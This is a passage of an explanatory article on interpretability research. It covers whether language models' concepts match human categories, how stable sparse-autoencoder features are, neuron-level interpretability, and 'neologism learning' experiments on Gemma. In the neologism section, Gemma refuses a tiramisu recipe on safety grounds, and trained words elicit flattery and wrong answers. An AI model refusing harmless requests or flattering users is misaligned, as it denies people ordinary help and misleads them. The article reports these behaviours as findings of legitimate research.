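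Some edits had effects further up the hierarchy. When the researchers moved the town of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also placed it in Northern Africa instead of Western Asia, and in Africa instead of Asia. But the averages suggest that the levels of the hierarchy are only loosely connected. Where an edit should have changed all three levels, it changed the country in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. In at least about a third of cases, the model favoured the new continent while still favouring the old country.

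In the same study, the researchers' method used Llama 3.1 8B's representation of a dolphin to place it correctly among the cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises), but chose "fish" instead of "mammal" at the next level up. The model had apparently learned the narrow category better than that category's place in the wider hierarchy.

### Category boundaries and typicality

The case for divergence comes from *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), which used human judgments instead of WordNet as its standard. The study collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from three 1970s psychology studies in which people had rated how good an example each item was of its category. An orange, for example, is a more typical fruit than a squash. One of the lists includes "bat" as an atypical bird, which conflicts with WordNet, so even the human standards are inconsistent with each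 other.

The researchers took representations of the items from more than 40 models and grouped them with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters and tries to keep each point close to the centre of its cluster. They asked for as many clusters as there were human categories. To compare the two groupings, they used adjusted mutual information (AMI), which has this general form:

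AMI = (*I* − *I*<sub>chance</sub>) / (*I*<sub>max</sub> − *I*<sub>chance</sub>).

Here *I* is how much a person learns about an item's human category from its cluster, *I*<sub>chance</sub> is the amount expected from random groupings with the same cluster sizes, and *I*<sub>max</sub> is an upper limit. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means identical groupings.

All the models scored above chance, averaging about 0.45 with the vectors they store for words before any processing and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters (adjustable numbers), scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Word2vec did about as well as many recent models. If category boundaries come largely from word co-occurrence, as Nava and Wyart's theory implies, a small model should be able to learn them.

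An AMI of 0.55 indicates only partial agreement with human categories, but it doesn't prove a different way of thinking. The score drops when a model splits birds into songbirds and birds of prey, or merges fruit with vegetables, even if people would find both choices sensible. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the model's categories being broader or narrower than the human ones.

The models matched human judgements of typicality less closely. Shani and colleagues ranked items by how close each one's vector was to the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird". They compared this ranking with human typicality ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. BERT reached 0.38, but most models scored below 0.2. So a model can group robins and penguins together, as people do, without reflecting people's sense that a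 robin is a better example of a bird.

### The compression objective

Shani and colleagues go further and argue that models and people organise concepts for different purposes. Models, in their view, compress information aggressively, while people keep categories that are less efficient but richer in meaning. To test this, they score a set of categories *C* for items *X* as follows:

*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + β × distortion.

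The first term, complexity, is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is. For eight items, a single category gives 0 bits, two categories of four give 1 bit, and eight categories of one give 3 bits. The second term, distortion, is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category. Larger categories lower the complexity but usually raise the distortion. The weight β, which the researchers set to 1, controls the balance between the two. A lower *L* counts as more efficient.

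The models' clusters always had a lower *L* than the human categories. But the researchers measured distortion in each model's own space, and k-means works by reducing that distortion. The human categories were not fitted to that space, so if the two groupings differ, the human one will almost certainly have higher distortion for the same number of categories.

The complexity term may bias the comparison further. For a given number of categories, complexity is highest when all of them are the same size. The data set that Shani and colleagues plot has 552 items in ten categories. If the psychologist who compiled it chose roughly equal numbers for each, her experimental design would put the human categories close to the maximum for ten groups, about 3.3 bits, and clusters of uneven size would score lower.

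The difference in *L* is therefore poor evidence that models favour compression more than people do. It mostly repeats the AMI result that the two groupings differ. A fairer test would also build a space from people's similarity judgments and score both sets of categories there. If the models' clusters were more efficient in that space too, the claim would be better supported. This objection does not affect the AMI and typicality results, which do not depend on *L*.

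### Closer agreement with other measures

The weak typicality result may depend partly on how the researchers measured similarity. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of measuring it in the Pythia models. The usual way is to compare the vectors for two words. The alternative is to find the neurons that respond more to sentences about each concept than to other sentences, and measure how much the two concepts' sets of neurons overlap.

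They compared both measures with human similarity ratings for 1,000 pairs of words. The correlation was at most 0.25 for the vectors but reached 0.79 for the neurons, close to the 0.84 they report for agreement between people. How similar the models look to people therefore depends heavily on the measure. The neuron measure may somewhat overstate the similarity, because a language model wrote the sentences, and a sentence about cats may also mention dogs. Two concepts could then share neurons because their sentences shared topics.

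Neuron overlap also revealed a hierarchy. Of the neurons shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" in the largest model, 42% also responded to "animal", compared with less than 10% in the two baselines. Fedzechkina and colleagues wrote short hierarchies for this test because they often found those in WordNet unintuitive.

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA3-70B several examples of descriptions paired with words, followed by a description on its own, such as "Earth's natural satellite". They then took the model's representation at the point where it was about to name the thing described. Using descriptions instead of single words avoids the ambiguity of words like "bat".

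The representations placed 91% of objects in the category that people had assigned. They also predicted human ratings of objects on scales such as the speed or size of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82 across the 52 combinations of category and scale that Xu and colleagues tested. Agreement was lower when people saw pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. The model's representations predicted 52% of these choices. Guessing would predict 33%, and the highest achievable score is about 68% because people's own answers are not fully consistent. Errors were most common when people had relied on colour or texture.

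Neither study measured typicality, so neither overturns the result from Shani and colleagues. Their main typicality figures use stored word vectors, the kind of measure that did badly in the Pythia comparison. But they also tried later-layer representations of the words in a sentence, and the correlations were even weaker. Applying the neuron method or the description method to the same typicality ratings would help show how much of the gap is due to the measure.

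### Theories that predict convergence

Two theories predict this kind of agreement. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, set out the *natural abstraction hypothesis* in 2021. It starts from the observation that most details of a thing have no effect far away. To predict how the air in a room will affect a balloon, for example, one needs the temperature and pressure but not the position of every molecule. Any system that has to predict the world with limited resources would benefit from learning summaries like these. Wentworth proposes that people's everyday concepts are largely such summaries, and that many different learning systems, including AI models, will arrive at roughly the same ones.

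In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which concerns only AI models. As Xu and colleagues summarise it, models will converge on a universal representation of reality despite differences in their data, design and training objectives. The hypothesis covers models trained on images as well as text.

There is good evidence that language models' representations converge. Xu and colleagues compared 67 models and found that those better at naming things from descriptions had more similar representations. The more a model's representations resembled LLaMA3-70B's, the better it did on other tests of language and reasoning (correlation 0.83).

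Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, found that context also changes concepts in similar ways across models. They put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence and then into others that drew attention to aspects such as the feelings or situations associated with the word. The representations moved by different amounts and in different directions, but words that moved in similar ways in one model tended to do so in another. The researchers could use one model's pattern to predict movements in a second model better than chance.

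However, large networks can score well by chance on measures of similarity between models. Gröger and colleagues (2026) introduced a correction that repeatedly shuffles which item in one model corresponds to which in the other, and counts only similarity above what nearly all the shuffled versions reach. After this correction, models still agreed on local neighbourhoods (which items are closest to a given item), but their agreement on the global arrangement was weaker. The researchers call their revised claim the *Aristotelian* representation hypothesis.

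Two models might both place "dolphin" closest to "whale" and "porpoise", for example, while one puts the whole group near land mammals and the other puts it near fish. If the Aristotelian view is right, models should agree more on narrow categories than on the upper levels of a taxonomy, and a test that scores the upper levels would make them look less alike. How much models agree globally may also depend on which models are compared. Hu and colleagues used the same correction and still found a shared geometry across 23 language models.

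### Why agreement between models is not agreement with people

Convergence among language models is weaker evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis than it seems, because most of these models learned to predict the next word from similar collections of human text. Nava and Wyart's result describes one way that shared text could produce convergence. If co-occurrence shapes the geometry, models trained on similar text will develop similar representations whether the patterns come from the world or only from how people write about it. Hu and colleagues report that the similarity between models goes beyond co-occurrence and depends on coherent context, but that context is also human text.

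Shared gaps can have the same effect. Writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow, because readers already know. Xu and colleagues suggest that language may be an inefficient source for such facts, or may lack them entirely. Language models could then agree closely with each other about objects while all differing from people on colour and texture, the properties on which LLaMA3-70B did worst.

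Models can also agree with each other because each is trained on far more text than anyone could read. Several models might learn the same statistical pattern that no person has noticed, and an ontology-based test would give them all lower scores for it. Their agreement would be some evidence that the pattern is real and not an accident of one training run, but the pattern could equally be a regularity in how people write, like the one that led BERT to group mothers with housekeepers.

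A stronger test of the natural abstraction hypothesis would compare people with systems that learned from something other than human descriptions, such as AlphaZero, which taught itself chess. Grandmasters were able to learn new concepts from AlphaZero, which is compatible with the hypothesis if people would have reached the same concepts with more practice. But AlphaZero also shows that a capable system can form useful concepts before any human has them.

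## Whether unmatched features belong to the model or to the method that finds them

An unmatched feature is evidence of a new concept only if it comes from the model and not from the procedure that extracted it. BERT's clusters may come from the procedure, because the algorithm had to put every word into some cluster. Sparse autoencoders don't force words into groups, but what they find depends on how many features the researcher allows, how many can be active at once, and the random numbers that training starts with.

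### How a sparse autoencoder works

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form. The first equation gives each feature's activity for a word's representation *h*, and the second rebuilds *h* from those activities:

*z* = σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*ĥ* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

The list *z* has one number for each feature, and the function σ makes most of these numbers zero and none of them negative. Each column of the table *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature. The rebuilt version *ĥ* is therefore a sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activity, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

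*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α*L*<sub>reg</sub>(*z*).

The first term is the error in rebuilding *h*. The second, weighted by α, is a penalty on activity, often the sum of all the activities. A popular variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activities for each word. Neither version rewards a feature for matching a human concept or anything the model uses in its own calculations.

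An example adapted from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) shows how the settings affect the result. Suppose a model represents a text about a dog as *p* + *d* and a text about a cat as *p* + *c*, where *p*, *d* and *c* are directions for "pet", "dog" and "cat", all of length 1 and at right angles to each other.

If the dictionary has room for one feature, the best direction is 2*p* + *d* + *c*. This feature is active on both texts, so it looks like "pet". But it rebuilds the dog text as *p* + ½*d* + ½*c*, with a squared error of ½. With two features, *p* + *d* and *p* + *c*, the autoencoder rebuilds both texts exactly, and no feature is active on both.

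With three features, the autoencoder could learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, but each text would then need two active features. TopK with *k* = 1 allows only one. A penalty on total activity also discourages separate features, because their total activity is 2 on each text, while the combined feature's is only √2, about 1.41. The same model can therefore appear to have or lack a concept of "pet", depending on the researcher's settings.

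### Splitting and absorption

Researchers call the change from one pet feature to two *feature splitting*. Peng and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, where a small dictionary had a general San Francisco feature and a larger dictionary had features for particular places such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Splitting usually produces a granularity mismatch, and people can easily name the narrower features.

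A dictionary with too few features can produce categories that no ontology has. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, Peng and colleagues found one that was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the robots of the *Transformers* films. These topics had separate features in a dictionary of 131,072. The grouping came from the smaller dictionary's limited size, although the model's representations of the topics must have had something in common, presumably the shared word.

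In *absorption*, a general feature does not activate where a more specific one is active. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a known example with a feature for "starts with the letter L" and another for the word "lion". If the "lion" feature's direction also includes the first-letter information, that feature alone can represent both the word and its first letter. The general feature then activates on words that start with L, except "lion".

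Peng and colleagues measured this for words that start with "a" in a Google model that turns whole texts into lists of numbers. For each dictionary, the table gives the share of words with a given two-letter beginning that activated the general "a" feature.

| Features in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
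| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle dictionary had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each of their directions included part of the direction for "a". A tester with only that dictionary would find a feature for all words beginning with "ah" and a scattering of other words beginning with "a". That feature would fail any matching test with a 90% threshold, and it might look like a rule that only the model uses.

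Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, distinguish between hard and soft absorption. In hard absorption, a "tennis" feature does not activate on an image that activates "tennis racket". In soft absorption, "tennis" stays active but gets weaker as "tennis racket" gets stronger. Using scores that need no reference taxonomy, they found that both forms damage the hierarchies autoencoders learn from images. A test that compares these hierarchies with WordNet would penalize the model for this damage.

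### Training again with a different seed

One check is to retrain the autoencoder, changing only the seed, the number that determines its random starting weights. A feature that comes from the model should reappear.

Paulo and Belrose matched the features of two runs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its match was at least 0.7 for both the weights that detect the feature and the weights that rebuild the representation. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of them. Two runs on the much smaller Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any other run.

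Later studies found more agreement, mostly with smaller dictionaries.

| Study | Model | Features in the dictionary | Share that reappears in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 32,768 | 54.5% |
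| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the models differ and Paulo and Belrose's rule is stricter than that of the other two studies, which compared only the rebuilding directions. The Gemini rows all use the same rule, and there agreement clearly falls as the dictionary grows, but the number of features that reappear rises from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. A larger dictionary therefore adds many features that a second run would find, along with many it would miss.

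Whether a feature reappears across training runs also depends on the type of autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The older design, which penalises total activity, produced less than 1% unstable features but rebuilt the representations less accurately. Longer training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after ten billion word pieces.

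These unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, and 39% of their machine-written descriptions mentioned substrings (fragments of words), compared with 11% for stable features. A tester who couldn't match an unstable feature to a human concept would therefore often be looking at a feature that tracks part of a word. Removing unstable features did little harm to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their rarity.

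Although single unstable features rarely reappeared, together they covered much the same region of the space from run to run, so they were not pure noise. Similarly, a map with north and east as its axes and a map with northeast and northwest can both give the position of every building in a town, though they share no axis. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could explain the instability, using artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which they confined to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the features they found for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. An unstable feature can therefore be an arbitrary direction within a region that does belong to the model, in which case a researcher should study the whole region instead of trying to name the direction.

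The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise reports that broad groups of related features may be more consistent than single features. Researchers may not always need to train many autoencoders to learn which features to trust. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares six predictors of stability in the small model Pythia-70m. The best predictor was how crowded a feature's neighbourhood was, which researchers can measure from one training run.

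### The theory of atomic features

Seed instability suggests that a model may have no single correct list of features. Peng and colleagues argue that it could have one after all, and that autoencoders recover only part of it. They start from the *linear representation hypothesis*, which treats a model's representation of a text *x* as a weighted sum of directions:

*f*(*x*) = *Az*(*x*) = *z*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)*a*<sub>1</sub> + … + *z<sub>M</sub>*(*x*)*a<sub>M</sub>*.

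There are *M* features in all. The direction of feature *i* is *a<sub>i</sub>*, and *z<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is its activity, which is never negative. For any one text, at most *K* features are active. The theory also needs the directions to be distinct enough that nobody could confuse two sets of active features. Formally, for some fixed γ > 0 and every list *v* with at most 2*K* non-zero entries,

‖*Av*‖ ≥ γ‖*v*‖.

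The limit is 2*K* because two lists with *K* active features each can differ in up to 2*K* entries. If the lists differ, the two representations must differ too.

The uniqueness theorem compares this dictionary with any rival that meets the same conditions and also reproduces every representation exactly, *f*(*x*) = *Bu*(*x*). Let the rival have *m* features, with at most *k* active at once. Then:

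- *k* cannot be smaller than *K*.
- If *m* is smaller than *M*, then *k* must be at least 2*K*.
- If *m* = *M* and *k* = *K*, the rival is the same dictionary with its features in a different order.

Peng and colleagues call the features of this dictionary "atomic". They explain the idea with the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word shortens the daily description, but leaves the person no way to mention a tree on its own. Adding the word "nosidewalk" would let them call it a "nosidewalk sidewalktree", but that takes two words where "tree" would take one, and the vocabulary is no smaller than one with just "tree" and "sidewalk".

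The theorem also assumes that the features combine freely. For every choice of *K* features, there must be texts that activate exactly those, with strengths that vary enough to tell them apart. Categories in a taxonomy violate this assumption, because a text cannot be about hash browns without being about potatoes. The researchers have a separate theorem for families of one parent and two children. The directions are not unique in that case, because part of the parent's direction can move into a child's. But a large enough dictionary still has features that are active on nearly the right texts, which is what matters for comparing them with human categories.

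Peng and colleagues verified their proofs with the proof checker Lean. The theorem assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so the proofs do not establish that atomic features exist. The researchers acknowledge that a reader could take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the hypothesis.

To get predictions, they prove a second result for dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the share of texts on which feature *i* is active, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares for all features rarer than the *m*-th most common. A well-trained dictionary of size *m* recovers every feature for which

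*p<sub>i</sub>* ≥ *C* · *T*(*m*),

where *C* is a constant, provided that the researcher has chosen the right sparsity and no two features always occur together. The guarantee is modest. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features it covers grows only with the square root of *m*. In simulations the autoencoders recovered many more.

### Three tests of the theory

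Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model represents a whole text as one list of numbers, for uses such as search.

The first test was whether larger dictionaries contain the features found in small ones, as they should if small dictionaries contain the most common atomic features. Of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary. Changing only the seed at that size leaves 87% of Gemini's features with a match, so 72.6% across five larger sizes is high. Common features were also more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

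In the second test, the researchers varied the training texts. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections, including one built from Wikipedia data and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of features had a match in the dictionary from another collection. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which the data vary most, the share was mostly around 0% and never above 15%. Some of the collections overlapped, since one contained all the others, so the higher figures are probably partly due to shared texts. Principal components also depend heavily on the exact mix of data, so they are an easy baseline to beat.

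For the third test, the researchers looked for known hierarchies of words (by first letters), cities (by country and continent), and species (by biological classification). For both broad and narrow categories, the best single feature fitted its category most closely, on average, in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features. The "a" feature declined and recovered as predicted, but the dip disappeared when the researchers allowed 128 active features at every dictionary size. Much splitting may therefore come from allowing too few active features, as in the pet example with *k* = 1.

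The first two tests are the useful ones for unmatched features, because they do not depend on human categories. They are good evidence that a large part of what an autoencoder finds is there in the model. But many features could still be accidents. More than a quarter of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries failed to persist, as did over half of those in the 32,768-feature dictionaries. Agreement between the two embedding models was even lower, with their largest dictionaries sharing about 11,000 features (8%) at a correlation of 0.7 and 27,000 (21%) at 0.5.

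Other evidence counts against the hypothesis the theory rests on. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that, when added to a language model's representations at four strengths, made the model do a different task at each. In a second experiment, two vectors each produced one behaviour, and their sum produced an unrelated third. If a direction always stood for one concept, adding more of it should strengthen that concept, and adding two directions together should combine their concepts.

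A defender of the theory could object that an optimiser found these vectors and that a model might never produce them when reading ordinary text. Hewitt anticipates this objection and answers that nobody has defined what would make a vector natural. The experiments test how a model responds to altered representations, so they do not show whether ordinary representations are sums of atomic features. But they do make it risky to assume that a model uses a direction as a single concept just because the direction is stable.

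### Stability and names

A feature that recurs across seeds, sizes and training texts is unlikely to be an accident of extraction. But a feature that people can name may not recur. Paulo and Belrose found features that appeared in one run and had no close counterpart in another, yet still had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

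Machine-written descriptions can fit features of a network that has learned nothing. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but many descriptions scored well. Researchers have run a similar control on protein models by shuffling their weights.

Stable features get better descriptions on average. In the GPT-2 study, perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because people also describe endless situations with a limited vocabulary, so human language and AI models may both be pushed towards the same concepts. They point out that nearly all languages have words for "river", "red" and "knee". This is a hypothesis about people, and their theorems would also hold for features that nobody could recognise.

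The best candidate for an unnamed concept would be a feature that reappears in almost every run but that people have tried and failed to describe. However, looking only at stable features could miss unnamed concepts, because stable features tend to be common, and people are more likely to have a word for something they meet often. A concept that is real but rare and unnamed could easily fail to reappear across runs.

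### Reading single neurons

Researchers could avoid the problems of autoencoders by studying the model's own neurons, which don't change from one analysis to the next. They had mostly given up on this because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, but several results from 2026 suggest that they gave up too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's calculations about as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

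*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity, and each side is counted separately. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started had weaker tools and found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

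Cammarata argues that most neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated inputs developed those responses step by step during training. One began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A tester who saw only the finished neuron would find a category that fits no ontology, though the neuron's history makes it easy to understand.

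An odd category can also make sense once researchers look at what a neuron does instead of what activates it. A neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activity, to the representation that the model passes from layer to layer (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on texts about the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, but the automatic description of when it is active does not mention "John". Across Shone and Dunlap's samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

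For that last figure, Shone and Dunlap read each neuron's contribution with a tool called the J-lens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) built this tool to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, so a concept without a word would be hard to detect with it.

Cammarata's percentages are also rough, because they come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job and how much weight to give weak activity. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that weak activity matters little. In a related Qwen model, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the network they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only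 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy, though a description that was far too broad might also pass that test. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated jobs.

In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models. For each word, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. The group has not yet tested the 90% estimate.

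If that estimate holds up, many unmatched autoencoder features are probably products of the method, and only a small share of neurons are candidates for concepts that people cannot describe. That share could still include many neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million, going by inneratom-ai's figures, and 2% of those would be 26,000. Most neurons with a description would also fail to match an ontology, and so would count as unlisted. WordNet, for example, has no entry for "makes the word 'John' more likely".

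Even if neurons are clean, autoencoders could still be the right tool for the representation that passes between layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra features into that representation, where space is limited, but not into the neurons. A concept also need not belong to any one neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. A new concept could likewise be a pattern across neurons that each have an ordinary description, and an audit that examines one neuron at a time would miss it.

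## Testing unnamed concepts by their effects and by teaching them

A stable feature that nobody can describe might be an unnamed concept or a useless pattern. Researchers can learn more by testing whether a word for the feature changes what a model does, or whether studying examples of it makes someone better at a task. So far the evidence comes from language models taught familiar concepts under new names, and from the chess program AlphaZero.

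### The case for new words

In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues describe human and machine concepts as overlapping sets, each with some concepts the other lacks. They conclude that people and models need new shared words.

A useful word is neither too specific nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and "thing" covers so much that a listener learns almost nothing from it. Hewitt and colleagues think that a complete map of a network's calculations would likewise be too detailed, and that test scores are too coarse. Words can also combine, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

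One objection is that models will come to share human concepts as they improve, so the gap will close without new words. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap narrowed while models were catching up with people, but should widen once models overtake them. This is a prediction, and their main support for it is AlphaZero. They also cite meaningless prompt changes that drastically alter a model's answer, but these are weak evidence of a different concept, since the model may simply be making a mistake.

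The position paper also describes small experiments with Google's Gemma models. In one, Gemma wrote several answers to each question and graded them. The researchers then trained a new word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-graded answers. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" the new word, Gemma's average grade was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". When they asked for a tiramisu recipe using "not" and the new word, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often the answers it graded lowest. The word had captured something about Gemma's standards, but English can already express "don't refuse".

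### How neologism learning works

A neologism is a new word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues developed neologism learning, a five-step method, and tested it on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, 2025).

1. Freeze the model, so that none of its existing parameters can change.
2. Add one word to its vocabulary. The word needs an embedding, the list of numbers that the model looks up whenever it reads that word. The new embedding starts as a copy of an ordinary word's, either "accurate" or "single".
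3. Train only those numbers. The researchers took 700 varied questions and added "Give me a ~concept answer", where "~concept" stands for the new word. A stronger model supplied answers that showed the concept, such as answers one sentence long.
4. Ask the model what the new word means.
5. Put its description in a prompt in place of the word, and measure whether the answers change in the same way. The researchers call this plug-in evaluation.

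For each question *x*, training compares an answer that shows the concept, *y<sub>c</sub>*, with one of Gemma's usual answers, *y<sub>r</sub>*. Let *r*(*y*) be the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become since training began. The training minimises

*L* = −log σ(β[*r*(*y<sub>c</sub>*) − *r*(*y<sub>r</sub>*)]) − log σ(β*r*(*y<sub>c</sub>*)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. The first term rewards the new word for raising the probability of the wanted answer more than that of the usual one. The second rewards it for making the wanted answer more probable outright. (The printed formula has a plus sign where the standard method it builds on has a minus, which looks like a slip.) Since the rest of the model is frozen, it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is not in the prompt.

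The score is the share of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers that a word or description closes:

score = (result − usual) / (training − usual).

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the one-sentence training answers averaged 1.2. A word that brought the average down to about 22 would score 50%. A score above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the training answers.

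| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% ("voluminous") |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% ("identical") |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% ("statement") |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% ("single") |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% ("unparalleled") |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% ("nonfunctional") |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% ("tiny") |
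| **Average** | **92%** | **83%** | **39%** |

The long descriptions did surprisingly well, given that the training data contained examples but no definitions. For wrong answers, Gemma wrote of "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". However, Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger Google model, wrote the final description of each word as an instruction, based on Gemma's replies to a twelve-question survey. If those replies demonstrated the behaviour as well as describing it, Gemini could have inferred it from the demonstration. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with the word "like".

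The new words behaved only partly like ordinary ones. When a request combined two of them, the average score was 52%, which rose to 76% after the researchers trained the words in more varied sentences, including some with "not". Stronger models could also learn such words without training. With ten examples in the prompt, Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 96% on five of the concepts, compared with 46% for Gemma.

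### The word "lack"

Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on one-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for ten synonyms, one of which was "lack". Columbia University's *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's own account of the work, says this looked like a failure, but they tried the word anyway in an informal test. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions cut Gemma's mean answer length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its lack answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." For Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had no training on the new word, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

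The researchers call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, a word that seems to people unrelated to the new word but has much the same effect on a model. The concept, brevity, is already familiar to people, so at most its link to the word "lack" is new.

The link between "lack" and short answers makes some sense. Gemma's full reply included an invented etymology, in which the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and then listed "no", "absence", "zero" and "void" along with "lack". "Lack" is a reasonable synonym for "without", and an answer without most of its usual content is short.

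"Statement" was a more effective synonym than "lack". It brought the average down to 7.0 sentences, closing 86% of the gap by the scoring rule above, compared with 65% for "lack". A person might well suggest "statement" for a one-sentence answer.

Hewitt and colleagues relied on their own sense of which words would seem odd to people. A small survey could test whether people asked for "a lack answer" might also keep it short. Comparing "lack" with other nouns that sound wrong in the same sentence would also help. Not every word shortens the answers, since "record", another of Gemma's suggestions, left the average at 42.8. "Lack" also affects Gemini, so the link is not unique to Gemma, but Google makes both models and they may have learned it from similar training data.

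Hewitt's account offers a reason to think the new word meant more than "one sentence". Asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer does not produce the same clipped tone as asking for a "lack" answer. Training may therefore have linked the word to a style that nobody specified, though English can still describe that style with words such as "terse" or "telegraphic".

### Leftovers from the starting word

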